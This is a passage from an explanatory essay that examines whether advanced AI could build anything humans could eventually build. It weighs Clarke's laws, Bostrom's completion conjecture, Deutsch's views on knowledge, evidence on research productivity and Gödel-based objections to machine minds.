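# Can AI build anything humans could build given enough time? The claim and the "sufficiently advanced technology" argument

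## What is being claimed, and where does Clarke's dictum come in?

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the claim that sufficiently advanced AI could build anything humans could eventually build, and could do so sooner. Forecasters use this claim to get from "AI will become very capable" to specific predictions, such as an end to ageing or spacecraft that copy themselves as they spread from star to star. Critics often find these predictions hard to take seriously. In a typical exchange, a forecaster predicts that advanced AI will design microscopic machines that repair the body cell by cell, a critic objects that this is magic rather than engineering, and the forecaster quotes the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic."

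The Clarke reply is common and has blunter variants. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who objected in MIT Technology Review (2017) that nobody can refute claims about magical future technology, reports that people tell him he does not understand how powerful such an AI will be. The reply is separate from the central claim, since a person can believe everything the forecaster predicts and still think Clarke's line is a poor reason for believing it.

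### The claim as its proponents state it

The machine in these forecasts is usually a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition is the usual one, means by this a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An early version appears in Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he names scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the domains. He also says what falls short. The chess computer Deep Blue does, because it is good at only one thing. So does the scientific community, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect and does many things worse than a single person can. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.)

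Bostrom compares a superintelligence with the best individual human brains, whereas the central claim compares AI with the whole species working for as long as it likes. He writes that a superintelligence would do research much better than any human, but only "possibly better even than all humans taken together". Someone can therefore accept that superintelligence will arrive without accepting that it could match everything humanity would ever do.

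Proponents state the claim with varying force. The question-and-answer site AISafety.info gives the plainest version in *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible even for it?*, which says that such an AI could do "anything that we can imagine humanity doing (and more)", with the laws of physics as the only hard limit. This version doesn't say how soon. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom says he thinks it likely that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology we can now foresee, including weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely, the elimination of disease, the copying of human minds into computers and the revival of people frozen after death. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, wrote more loosely that "all sorts of" theoretically possible technologies could follow quickly. His boldest wording is in a passage published by the interviewer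 Vikas Shah, where he says that the "whole panoply of physically possible technologies could be realized in short order".

The claims range from "any technology we can foresee", a finite list that people wrote down in advance, to "the whole panoply of physically possible technologies", which includes things nobody has thought of and perhaps things no human ever would. Proponents also add cautions. For example, AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* denies that such a system would be infinitely intelligent or able to solve any problem.

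### Four premises

These are mostly statements of a conclusion, and the reasons have to come from elsewhere. For some particular technology X, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. Humans would eventually build X.
2. A machine can do the intellectual work that building X involves.
3. The machine can do that work faster than humans can.
4. Nothing else that building X requires is missing.

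If all four hold, the machine can have X before humans would have. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one of the four.

How much the claim covers depends on what humans would eventually build. If humans would never build starships, an AI that can build whatever humans would build might still never build one. Proponents who want the claim to cover starships need something like Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, the hypothesis that a civilisation that keeps developing will in the end obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology offers. The word "eventually" also involves an idealisation, since it refers to what humans would do if they neither died out nor lost interest.

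Bostrom's case for machine thought is that the brain is a physical system that already has general intelligence, so engineers could in principle copy it piece by piece. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a rough calculation of how fast a machine could think. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of each neural firing, the machine would still think ten thousand times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as an indication of what physics allows, and they do not claim that a thousand operations would be enough to simulate a real neuron in detail.

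The last premise gets the least attention, perhaps because it is easy to leave unstated. New technology requires materials, energy, instruments, money and time for experiments as well as thinking. *How powerful would a superintelligence become?*, on AISafety.info, likewise says that a superintelligence's power would depend on the resources it controls as well as on its cognition and its inventions. Bostrom's 2009 essay says that human brain power is "arguably" the chief factor limiting the rate at which civilisation develops, which would make the other inputs matter less. If that assumption is right, extra intelligence removes most of the wait for new technology, but otherwise a very fast designer may spend most of its time waiting for the other inputs.

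Clarke gives an example of a design that could not be built when it was conceived. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage worked out the principles of an automatic computer, his "analytical engine", and spent much of his life and fortune trying to build it. Clarke says the ideas were sound, but nobody could yet make cogs and gears precise enough. He also says Babbage's efforts helped to create the machine-tool industry, so a proponent can answer that intelligence can sometimes produce the missing input, although in this case not within Babbage's lifetime.

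### Possible, eventual, soon

The claim comes in three strengths. The weakest is that AI could build X in principle, because no law of nature forbids it. A stronger version is that AI would eventually build X. The strongest is that AI would build X soon after becoming sufficiently advanced.

AISafety.info counts a Dyson sphere, a vast set of structures around a star that captures most of its light, among the things physics permits. An argument that one is possible in principle needs only the physics. An argument that AI will eventually build one also needs a reason to think that somebody (or something) will want it and keep wanting it through a very long project. An argument that AI will build one soon needs an estimate of how long it takes to mine, move and assemble an enormous mass of material. Evidence that a Dyson sphere is possible may therefore not make it any more likely that AI will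 build one soon.

Clarke went from the weakest to the middle version in a single sentence. In *Profiles of the Future*, he wrote that anything theoretically possible "will be achieved in practice" whatever the technical difficulties, "if it is desired greatly enough" (1999 edition, extracted at length in Arsov, 2025, *Quotes*). The final condition matters a good deal, as Clarke's foreword to that edition shows. He had never imagined that people would reach the Moon and then abandon it, and he said that the length of the gap depended on politics and economics as much as on technology.

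### From "some time" to "one short time"

Going from "eventually" to "soon" often involves a slip in logic that ordinary English hides. Compare two statements:

- For each technology X, there is some time by which AI could build X.
- There is one short time by which AI could build every X.

Let B(X, t) mean that AI could have built technology X by time t. The weaker statement is ∀X ∃t B(X, t), which means that for every technology there is some time by which AI could have built it, and that time may vary with the technology. The stronger statement reverses the order of the quantifiers to ∃T ∀X B(X, T), so a single time T must work for every technology, and it also requires T to be small.

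The weaker claim does not imply the stronger one. Suppose that the possible technologies form an endless list, and that AI needs one year to build the first, two for the second, three for the third, and so on. AI would eventually build each technology, but there would be no date by which it had built them all. If the list is finite, there is such a date, but it need not be soon.

Even a machine that thinks much faster than humans might not build a given technology soon. Suppose that only thinking took time, and that a machine thought ten thousand times faster than humanity. It would take under four days to develop a technology that would have taken humans a century, but a century to develop one that would have taken them a million years. A constant speed-up divides every wait by the same number, so the machine's waits have an upper limit only if the human ones do. The machine could therefore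 develop the hardest technologies sooner than humans would and still not develop them soon, and these tend to be the technologies in the most striking forecasts.

An advocate can repair the argument by defending such a ceiling, a single length of time within which anything achievable could be built. Clarke suggested one when he wrote that, at the present rate of progress, it was impossible to imagine any achievable technical feat that would take more than another hundred years. His only support for this was the pace of progress and his failure to imagine exceptions. He did not rely on the limit, and went on to say that ten years and ten thousand were all the same for the purposes of his book, because his concern was "with what, not with when". Clarke therefore gives little support to forecasts about timing, even for a forecaster who shares his confidence about what is possible.

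A related mistake is to assume that if AI could build any one of these things, it could build all of them together. AI might be able to build either of two things by a certain date but not both, because they compete for the same factories or energy. Success with one may also remove the reason for building the other. Clarke noticed that perfect communication would discourage travel, and he explained that in such cases he had described each possibility "as if the other did not exist". That is a reasonable way to survey what might be possible, but the resulting list does not describe any single future.

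### Clarke's three laws

Clarke stated his first law in "Hazards of Prophecy: The Failure of Imagination", an essay in the original 1962 edition of *Profiles of the Future*. The essay describes how Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the inner structure of the atom, made fun of people who hoped to harness its energy. The first nuclear chain reaction came five years after Rutherford's death. From this and similar cases, Clarke concluded that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, but "very probably wrong" when he says it is impossible. Clarke defined "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics.

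The second law began as an unnumbered remark in the same essay, where Clarke wrote that people can find out where the possible ends only by going slightly beyond it, into what seems impossible. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, the French translation of the book made the remark a law, and Clarke acknowledged this in a footnote to his 1973 revision. In the same footnote he added the third law, the one about magic, and said he would stop there because three laws had been good enough for Newton.

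People often date the third law to 1962 as well, an easy mistake because the surrounding essay is that old. *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, describes a library check of the 1962 edition that could not find the sentence. The blog's readers traced it to a letter by Clarke in *Science* on 19 January 1968, headed "Clarke's Third Law on UFO's". *Clarke's Laws*, a post on a linguists' mailing list, mentions a supposed speech of 1967. The idea was older than the wording, and the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* places it in a tradition of earlier science fiction.

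Isaac Asimov, Clarke's friend and fellow science fiction writer, added a corollary to the first law while writing about the popularity of pseudoscience in the February 1977 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. He wrote that if the lay public rallies round an idea denounced by distinguished but elderly scientists, and does so "with great fervour and emotion", the scientists are probably right after all. The corollary counters an obvious misuse of the first law, treating rejection by experts as a point in an idea's favour. Both are rules of thumb, and SF Encyclopedia calls Clarke's three laws "guidelines".

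### What the third law asserts

Clarke's third law is about observers, since both "sufficiently advanced" and "indistinguishable" depend on who is observing. If a technology is far enough beyond what an observer understands, that observer cannot tell it from magic.

His examples in "Hazards of Prophecy" support this reading. Clarke says that Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo or Benjamin Franklin would each soon see how a diesel engine or a helicopter worked. A computer or a nuclear reactor would baffle them, however clever they were, because they had no notion of electrons or atomic fission. Even a simple device could be beyond them. In outline, an early atomic bomb worked by suddenly bringing together two pieces of uranium 235, which released as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. A scientist before the twentieth century would have called that magic, and around 1890 he could even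 have explained why it was impossible, since no energy source he knew of came close to that figure.

In each case Clarke starts from a device that works and asks how it would look to someone who lacked the science behind it. He does not argue the converse, that anything that looks like magic can be built, and he did not believe it. His essay lists inventions that people had expected for centuries, including submarines, telephones, telepathy and communication with the dead, and he remarks that some may be impossible, without claiming to know which.

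In a Caltech magazine article from around 1970, Clarke predicted "ultra-intelligent machines", probably by 2001. He thought that either their arrival or contact with intelligent extraterrestrials would make any discussion of the future meaningless. Once either happened, he wrote, "all bets are off". He was not arguing that his third law made particular forecasts about advanced AI more credible.

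## Would humans eventually build everything that can be built?

The premise that humans would eventually build X sets the standard AI has to match, and that standard is very high if humans would eventually build everything physics allows. Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch both argue that humans face few limits besides physical ones, Bostrom by considering what happens to a civilisation that keeps doing research and Deutsch by considering what could stop it.

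### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) writes that if technology continues to develop on a broad front, one might expect people to obtain most of the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. He then offers a bolder version, the technological completion conjecture, which states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

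His reason is that neglect only delays a technology. A society that ignores one still improves its instruments and general understanding. Eventually, either another route leads to the same capability, or the ignored technology becomes so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". Both happened with Babbage's machines. Automatic computers arrived through electronics rather than better cogs, and in 1991, when precise machining was routine, London's Science Museum built another of his calculating engines from his drawings.

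Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be consistent with physical law but so hard to develop that people would never manage it, however long they tried. Or some important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues in other areas. Even if the conjecture is true, its condition might not hold, because research might stop. An existential disaster could stop it by destroying intelligent life from Earth or permanently crippling its prospects. In 2002 Bostrom suggested that it would be misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%.

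On difficulty, he argues that a long chain of feasible steps only takes time. A real barrier would be a system too complex and intolerant of error to develop by trial and error or by testing its parts separately. He doubts that such barriers would hold humanity near its present level, because they would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other promising route at once. This is a good argument for goals that can be reached by many routes, but the conjecture covers all important basic capabilities. If the only route to even one of them is blocked, the conjecture fails.

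His case against a deliberate halt leaves a similar gap. He points out that a halt would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years, which is hard to imagine. But a technology that nobody wants could go unbuilt without a ban. The conjecture's best defense here is that it covers only "important" capabilities, which somebody will presumably want sooner or later.

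Later summaries can lose that protection by omitting "important" and "basic". EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives the hypothesis as "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". This would include the ability to carve every mountain on the Moon into a chess piece, which physics appears to allow, though it is hard to imagine anyone paying for it. Bostrom's wording also refers to capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a few hours, rather than devices, such as a particular aeroplane. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anybody will use it.

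### Deutsch and the right knowledge

Deutsch made his argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the reader's notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quote at length. He argues that for any physical transformation someone might propose, "in a given time with given resources", either the laws of nature forbid it or it is "achievable, given the right knowledge". One of his examples, in the sive.rs extracts from *The Beginning of Infinity*, is a simple nuclear fusion reactor. Nobody could build one when he wrote, but physicists were confident that no law forbade it, so "it can only be a matter of knowing how".

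Deutsch (2012) argues in *Constructor Theory* that if no law of nature forbids a task, every obstacle to it is "parochial", a fact about people, such as their lack of knowledge or wealth, rather than about the task. Suppose instead that an obstacle would remain whatever anyone knew. Then the statement that it must always remain would itself express a law of nature, and that law would forbid the task, which contradicts the assumption that no law does.

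*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a post on the blog Fallible Pieces, concedes that Deutsch's claim can look like a tautology, since it seems to say only that we can solve a problem if we know how to solve it. The post replies that Deutsch is really denying that there are barriers to knowledge. That denial is not a tautology, but it leaves open whether anyone can find the right knowledge.

Anyone who knows the thirty-digit combination to an electronic safe can open it in a minute, so opening it is achievable given the right knowledge. Someone who had to guess, trying a billion combinations a second, would need about thirty trillion years to try them all, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. Deutsch would object that inventors do not search blindly. They guess at explanations, and a good explanation can eliminate most of the possibilities at once. That is often true, but whether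 such a shortcut exists depends on the problem, and his argument does not show that one always does. Treating the discovery itself as a physical transformation does not help, because his principle then implies only that we could make the discovery if we knew how.

A searcher with unlimited time and materials could eventually find any working design that has a finite description by testing all the designs in order of length, provided the tests are safe and a success is recognisable. But even a finite search can require more time and materials than a civilisation will ever have, as with the safe.

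Deutsch counts a task as possible only if some chain of steps leads from naturally occurring materials to the machine that performs it. This guarantees a physical route for builders who already know how, but leaves open whether others could learn how. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015), which uses the same framework, states that a possible task may never be performed, because nobody may ever build the machine for it.

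Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that science is already meeting "cognitive as well as physical and economic limits". Deutsch rejects the cognitive limits because he holds that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, but the economic limits need a separate answer.

### Permitted, affordable and wanted

X is physically possible if no law of nature rules it out. It is feasible for a group of people if they have the means to work out how to build it and then build it. It is wanted if people for whom it is feasible prefer it to anything else they could get with the same means, and still prefer it until they finish building it.

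Deutsch's example of turning hydrogen into gold shows how much what people can make may differ from what they would choose to make. Turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold requires at least (*M* − *m*)*c*² of energy, according to relativity, where *c* is the speed of light. Each extra gram therefore takes about 9 × 10¹³ joules, or 25 million kilowatt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2.5 million, thousands of times the price of a gram of gold, and Deutsch presumes that no real machine would come close to the minimum. Physics permits the process and a rich government could pay for a few grams, but nobody would want to while gold can be mined.

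Making a kilogram of gold is possible, but only with enough energy. Deutsch points out that the line between possible and impossible versions of this task is also a graph of the energy needed to make the gold. Likewise, building a starship is a different task from building one this century with today's industry.

He also expects affordability to matter less in future. He defines wealth as the set of transformations that someone could perform without creating new knowledge. A universal constructor would be a programmable machine able to perform any possible task, usually by building a more specialised machine first. Once such machines exist, he expects wealth to consist "almost entirely of knowledge". He may be right, but nobody has built a universal constructor, and even that machine would need matter and energy.

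People had the technology for crewed Moon landings and gave it up. The United States landed twelve people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 and then stopped. The country kept getting richer, but the rivalry with the Soviet Union no longer made further landings seem worth the money. The gap that followed surprised Clarke. It does not refute Bostrom, because people did obtain the capability, and a gap of some decades is far from "never". But it counts against forecasts that assume people will keep doing whatever they can do.

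### Is research getting more expensive?

If each step towards a technology costs more than the last, a long chain of feasible steps may take far longer than its length suggests. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, offer evidence that research does become less productive in this way. These economists treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

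They calculate research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the research effort. To measure effort, they divide research spending by the pay of highly educated workers. As the OECD explains, this gives the number of scientists the money could employ if none of it went on equipment or materials, which is different from a headcount.

Computer chips are a well-known case of falling research productivity. For nearly half a century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the end, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Across a sample of US firms, it fell by an average of around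 10% a year.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in the US economy as a whole by total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23 of that fall, and slower growth for less than a factor of 2. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found the same thing.

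These figures measure percentage growth, so they are easy to misread. Suppose a team adds ten units of performance every year, starting from 100. That is 10% growth in the first year but only 5% once performance reaches 200, so measured research productivity has halved even though the team still adds the same amount each year. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" To judge whether humans would reach a given technology, we need to know how much research the remaining steps would take, and we can't infer that from a falling growth rate per researcher. As the essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues, lower productivity also doesn't mean that progress must stop. In the cases Bloom and colleagues studied, growth often held steady because research effort kept rising.

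Some researchers also dispute whether ideas are the problem at all. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that the method infers the supply of ideas from economic growth, which depends on much else. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of seeds. If plant breeders produce better varieties every year but farmers do not buy them, yields stall. The method then shows research productivity falling, even though the breeders are doing as well as before.

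Fort and colleagues counted patents instead, using records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose. Early in the period, a firm that spent 10% more on research tended to get about 2.6% more patents, and by 2016 the figure was about 4.8%. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The decline was in the growth that patents do not explain, possibly because ideas now spread less readily from firm to firm.

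This is a serious challenge to the economy-wide figures. It probably matters less for chips, where Bloom and colleagues measured a technical property of the product rather than sales. Fort and colleagues also concede that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may be more important and harder to find. Even their later figure implies that a firm that doubled its research budget would get only about 40% more patents. Nintil considers the whole question too general to be useful, and prefers to ask, field by field, what is in the way and what it would take to remove it. That seems right for the premise about X, since a technology can be getting closer while the national average gets worse, or the reverse.

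### How a possible technology can stay out of reach

In the chip figures, research productivity falls by 6.8% a year, so each two-year doubling takes about 15% more research than the one before. Suppose the same rate applies to a technology that physics permits but that requires some measure of performance to double *n* times, and that a research workforce of fixed size achieves the first doubling in two years. The total time in years is then 2 × (1.15ⁿ − 1) / 0.15.

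| Doublings needed | Total improvement | Years if every doubling costs the same | Years if each costs 15% more | Workforce needed to do the last doubling in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 20 | 41 | 3.5 times the original |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 40 | 205 | 14 times |
| 40 | about a trillionfold | 80 | about 3,560 | 233 times |

Each advance takes more research effort than the last, but a growing workforce can make up for this, which is how Moore's law lasted as long as it did. Once the workforce cannot grow any more, each advance takes longer. The wait is still finite, so humans would eventually build everything that can be built if they never died out or lost interest.

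However, people also compare costs with benefits. Suppose the finished technology would be worth as much as a thousand years of that workforce's labour. Then it is worth building if it takes ten or twenty doublings, but not if it takes forty. Each step towards the forty-doubling version is feasible and no law of nature forbids the result, but at these costs nobody has a good enough reason to pay for every step.

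Bostrom would reply that general progress reduces the effort needed to develop neglected technologies. The figures for chips already include the benefit of such progress, since researchers had better computers and instruments every decade and still needed 18 times the effort. But Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because research effort rose so sharply. A technology that few people have worked on may still have plenty of easy steps left. Bostrom's mechanism therefore seems most plausible for neglected technologies, and least plausible for those that require further advances in heavily researched fields.

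If AI made research much cheaper, the forty-doubling technology might become worth building. So even if humans on their own would never build everything physics permits, AI might build some things that humans would not.

### What "anything humans could build" can mean

Nobody can list everything that humans could build. Deutsch gives one reason when he says the future of civilisation is unknowable because people have yet to create the knowledge that will affect it. He also argues that physics, as now practised, can show that a proposed machine is impossible, but cannot show that it is possible until somebody has designed something that would do the job. In his view, disputes about whether aeroplanes, nuclear power and, more recently, immortality were possible have rested on intuition rather than fundamental theory. Bostrom is more hopeful about calculating what unbuilt machines could do,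 though he grants that this will not always settle the question.

If "could" means only that physics permits it, the claim is that AI could build anything possible, and the comparison with humans adds nothing. If it means whatever humans would in fact have built, the claim is more modest, but it depends on what people would have wanted, what they could have paid for and how long they would have survived. Two forecasters could then agree about AI and still disagree about the claim because they disagree about what humans would have built.

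A more useful reading is that a sufficiently advanced AI could build whatever humans could build with given resources in a given time, using no more resources and less time. Establishing this wouldn't require a list of everything humans could build. We know that every even number is divisible by two without checking them all, because we have a reason that covers every case. Here the reason would have to be that a machine can supply everything humans contribute to invention, and a single contribution that no machine could match or replace might be enough to defeat this argument.

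The comparison does not by itself support any particular forecast. Someone who uses it to predict that AI will end ageing still needs evidence from biology that humans could end it given enough time.

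## Can a machine do all the intellectual work that humans do?

The human brain is one reason to think that a machine can do the thinking behind any invention. The brain designs bridges and vaccines, and as far as anyone can tell, it consists of ordinary matter obeying ordinary physical laws. If a machine can do whatever that matter does, it can do the intellectual work too. Proponents call the brain an existence proof, meaning an actual example that shows something is possible.

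### From brains to computers

The argument relies on three assumptions:

1. The brain does its intellectual work through physical processes alone.
2. A computer can simulate those processes accurately enough.
3. An accurate enough simulation would do the same intellectual work.

Few scientists dispute the first. The third can seem doubtful because, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out, a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculator gives correct sums, and builders could use a simulated engineer's bridge design just as they would a living engineer's. The central claim does not depend on whether the simulation would be conscious.

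People often defend the second assumption by citing the Church–Turing thesis, which grew out of work that the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing considered a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper by following fixed rules, without insight. He described a simple machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. The thesis is that this machine could calculate anything the clerk could, given unlimited time and tape. Ordinary computers can do whatever a Turing machine can until they run out of memory.

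However, the thesis concerns clerks who follow rules, and a brain might do something that no set of rules can reproduce. The existence proof therefore needs a further assumption about physics, such as Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The laws physicists have tested so far seem to fit this principle, but a future discovery could refute it.

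A brain simulation could probably be useful even if it were far from perfect. Neurons sometimes misfire at random, so the brain cannot depend on every detail of its chemistry. This matters for an objection by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who grants that a computer could reproduce human reasoning given infinite time and resources, but denies that anything except a biological brain could do so efficiently. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, concedes that copying a brain down to its noise and redundancy would probably be wasteful, but sees no reason why a machine built to solve problems would have to copy either.

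### One brain or eight billion?

The existence of brains does not show that a machine could do everything humans do at the cost of one brain. As the research group AI Impacts points out in *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), nobody can do every job as well as the best person at that job. Suppose each brain had room for the knowledge of only one career. A machine that could do any career would then have to store much more than a brain does, and might cost much more to run.

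AI Impacts treats the whole human population as an existing system that can do all human intellectual work. Together, people can do every task that any person can do, and each additional task requires only the labour of whoever does it. This shows that a system with the full human range is physically possible, but does little to show what resources a machine would need. Eight billion brains, at about 20 watts each, use about 160 gigawatts. A machine might need far less power, since many others also know most of what any one person knows.

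Hoel raises a different worry, that getting better at one kind of thinking tends to make a mind worse at others, so a generalist will lose to specialists. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others too. Even if Hoel is right, specialised machines would be enough for the central claim if they could divide up the work and combine the results.

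Even a physically possible machine may not be feasible to build. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact pattern of water going over Niagara Falls during the last ten minutes. People may never be able to reproduce it, because they could not describe it precisely enough and tiny errors would soon produce a different pattern. Intelligence is probably an easier target, because billions of brains that differ in many details can all think. People already make brains by having children, but that does not show that they can make intelligence in any other form.

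### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways in which a mind could greatly outperform humans. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", as Sotala puts it in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*

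These differences affect what each can do directly. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once might save only a little time. Groups do best on tasks they can split into independent parts, and they also have to spend time communicating.

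An improvement in quality can have the same effect as an enormous increase in speed. Suppose a mind has to sort *n* items, where *n* is a billion. A poor method takes about *n*² steps, or 10¹⁸, while a good one takes about *n* log₂ *n*, or 3 × 10¹⁰. Switching to the good method therefore has about the same effect as thinking 33 million times faster. A contributor to *Superintelligence 5* adds that a small improvement in method can suddenly make a particular task much quicker, whereas a small improvement in speed makes every task only slightly quicker.

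Bostrom argues that the three forms nevertheless have the same indirect reach, which is what a mind can do if it can first build other tools or minds. A fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. A large enough group could divide up the same research, and a mind of higher quality could design faster hardware or copy itself. Whichever form came first could eventually gain the abilities of the others.

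If this reasoning works, it may also apply to humans. If humans can build even one superintelligence, their indirect reach includes everything it could build. The claim that "AI could build anything humans could eventually build" then becomes almost trivial, because the humans in the comparison can use the AI. To avoid this, the central claim has to compare AI with humans who never build AI.

### Would unlimited time help a chimpanzee?

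Not all minds can have equal indirect reach. A chimpanzee that lived forever and thought a million times faster than other chimpanzees would have ample time to design a spacecraft, but it almost certainly never would. Bostrom himself uses animals to illustrate differences in quality, since, as Sotala explains, they cannot acquire human abilities even when humans train them intensively. The immortal chimpanzee could try many more things than other chimpanzees, but it could not write down a law of motion or tell which of its attempts had brought it closer to orbit. If it pressed keys at random for long enough, it would eventually type out a complete design for a working spacecraft, but it would not recognize the design.

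Some descendants of the common ancestors of chimpanzees and humans built rockets within about seven million years, but natural selection changed their brains along the way. Even if this counts as the ancestors reaching space, it happened because better minds replaced theirs. It gives no reason to think that the original minds would have succeeded by thinking for longer.

A mind therefore needs some minimum ability before more time or more copies will let it improve on itself. Deutsch thinks humans are above the only threshold that matters. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind, including a superintelligence, could understand. Another mind might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for both with computers and notes. Deutsch also believes a computer could run the program that makes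 people universal explainers, so his view supports the second premise, though he denies that machines would be a higher kind of mind.

Part of Deutsch's case is that humans can carry out any computation. Anyone who can follow simple rules can act as a Turing machine, so with enough time and paper a person could execute every step of a superintelligence's program by hand. But they could do so without understanding what the program does. Searle imagines following a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese and producing good answers without understanding a word. Deutsch would say that the person executing the superintelligence's program could also come to understand it, because explanations can always build on simpler ones. That may be true, but it does not follow from the fact that humans can carry out the steps.

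Running a program is also different from finding the right one. A contributor to *Superintelligence 5* imagines giving a monkey a very fast universal computer. The monkey might know that it wanted unlimited bananas, but it would not know how to use the computer to get them. Humans would do better, but they would still have to work out which program would solve their problem.

### How long is "enough time"?

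A fast AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations in a second. A person who performed one operation a second, without sleeping, would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years, to do the same work.

The person would also make mistakes. Suppose each operation has two possible results and the person has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. Repeating each operation 41 times and accepting the majority answer would reduce the chance of any error in the whole calculation to about 5%, but would lengthen the work to 1.3 billion years. This assumes the mistakes are independent, but someone who misunderstood a rule would make the same mistake all 41 times.

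Eight billion people could in theory complete the 10¹⁵ operations in about 35 hours, if they made no mistakes and the calculation divided perfectly between them. Many calculations do not divide this way, because each step needs the result of the step before. If all 10¹⁵ steps have to happen in order, additional people do not shorten the 32 million years at all. (A single chip would also take much longer than a second over such a calculation, because it reaches its full speed only by doing many operations at once.)

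A human could in principle do whatever a computer can, but only in the sense that someone could in principle empty a lake with a teaspoon. Deutsch may therefore be right that no mind could understand what humans cannot, even if Bostrom is also right that machines will perform intellectual tasks that humans cannot perform in practice.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds cannot be machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). They relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent system of axioms and rules, F, that covers basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F could prove G, it would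 be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

Lucas argued that a machine working by the rules of F could never prove G, but a human can see that G is true. Since this holds for any F, he concluded that no machine can match a human mathematician. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. If Penrose is right, the second assumption in the existence proof is false.

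Most logicians reject the argument, because humans can see that G is true only if they know that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To do better than the machine, Lucas would need to know that its rules never lead to a contradiction, and nobody knows how to check this for a system as complicated as a human mathematician's mind. Even experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years developing a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

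Even if Penrose is right about the brain, his conclusion would have a limited effect on the central claim. Designing a rocket does not seem to require anyone to recognise the truth of a Gödel statement about their own mind. And if the brain uses a process that computers cannot simulate, that process is still physical, so engineers might learn to build a device that uses it.

### Are minds too complex to model?

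In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that machines cannot match human intelligence because nobody can write the mathematics needed. They say human intelligence depends on a complex system, made up of the brain and body in their surroundings, that keeps changing without settling into a stable pattern and reacts differently in different contexts. Equations can describe parts of this system, but they think no equations could describe the whole accurately enough for a computer to reproduce what it does. They do not think machine learning avoids the problem, because it works reliably only where new cases resemble the examples it learned from, and human life keeps producing cases that do not.

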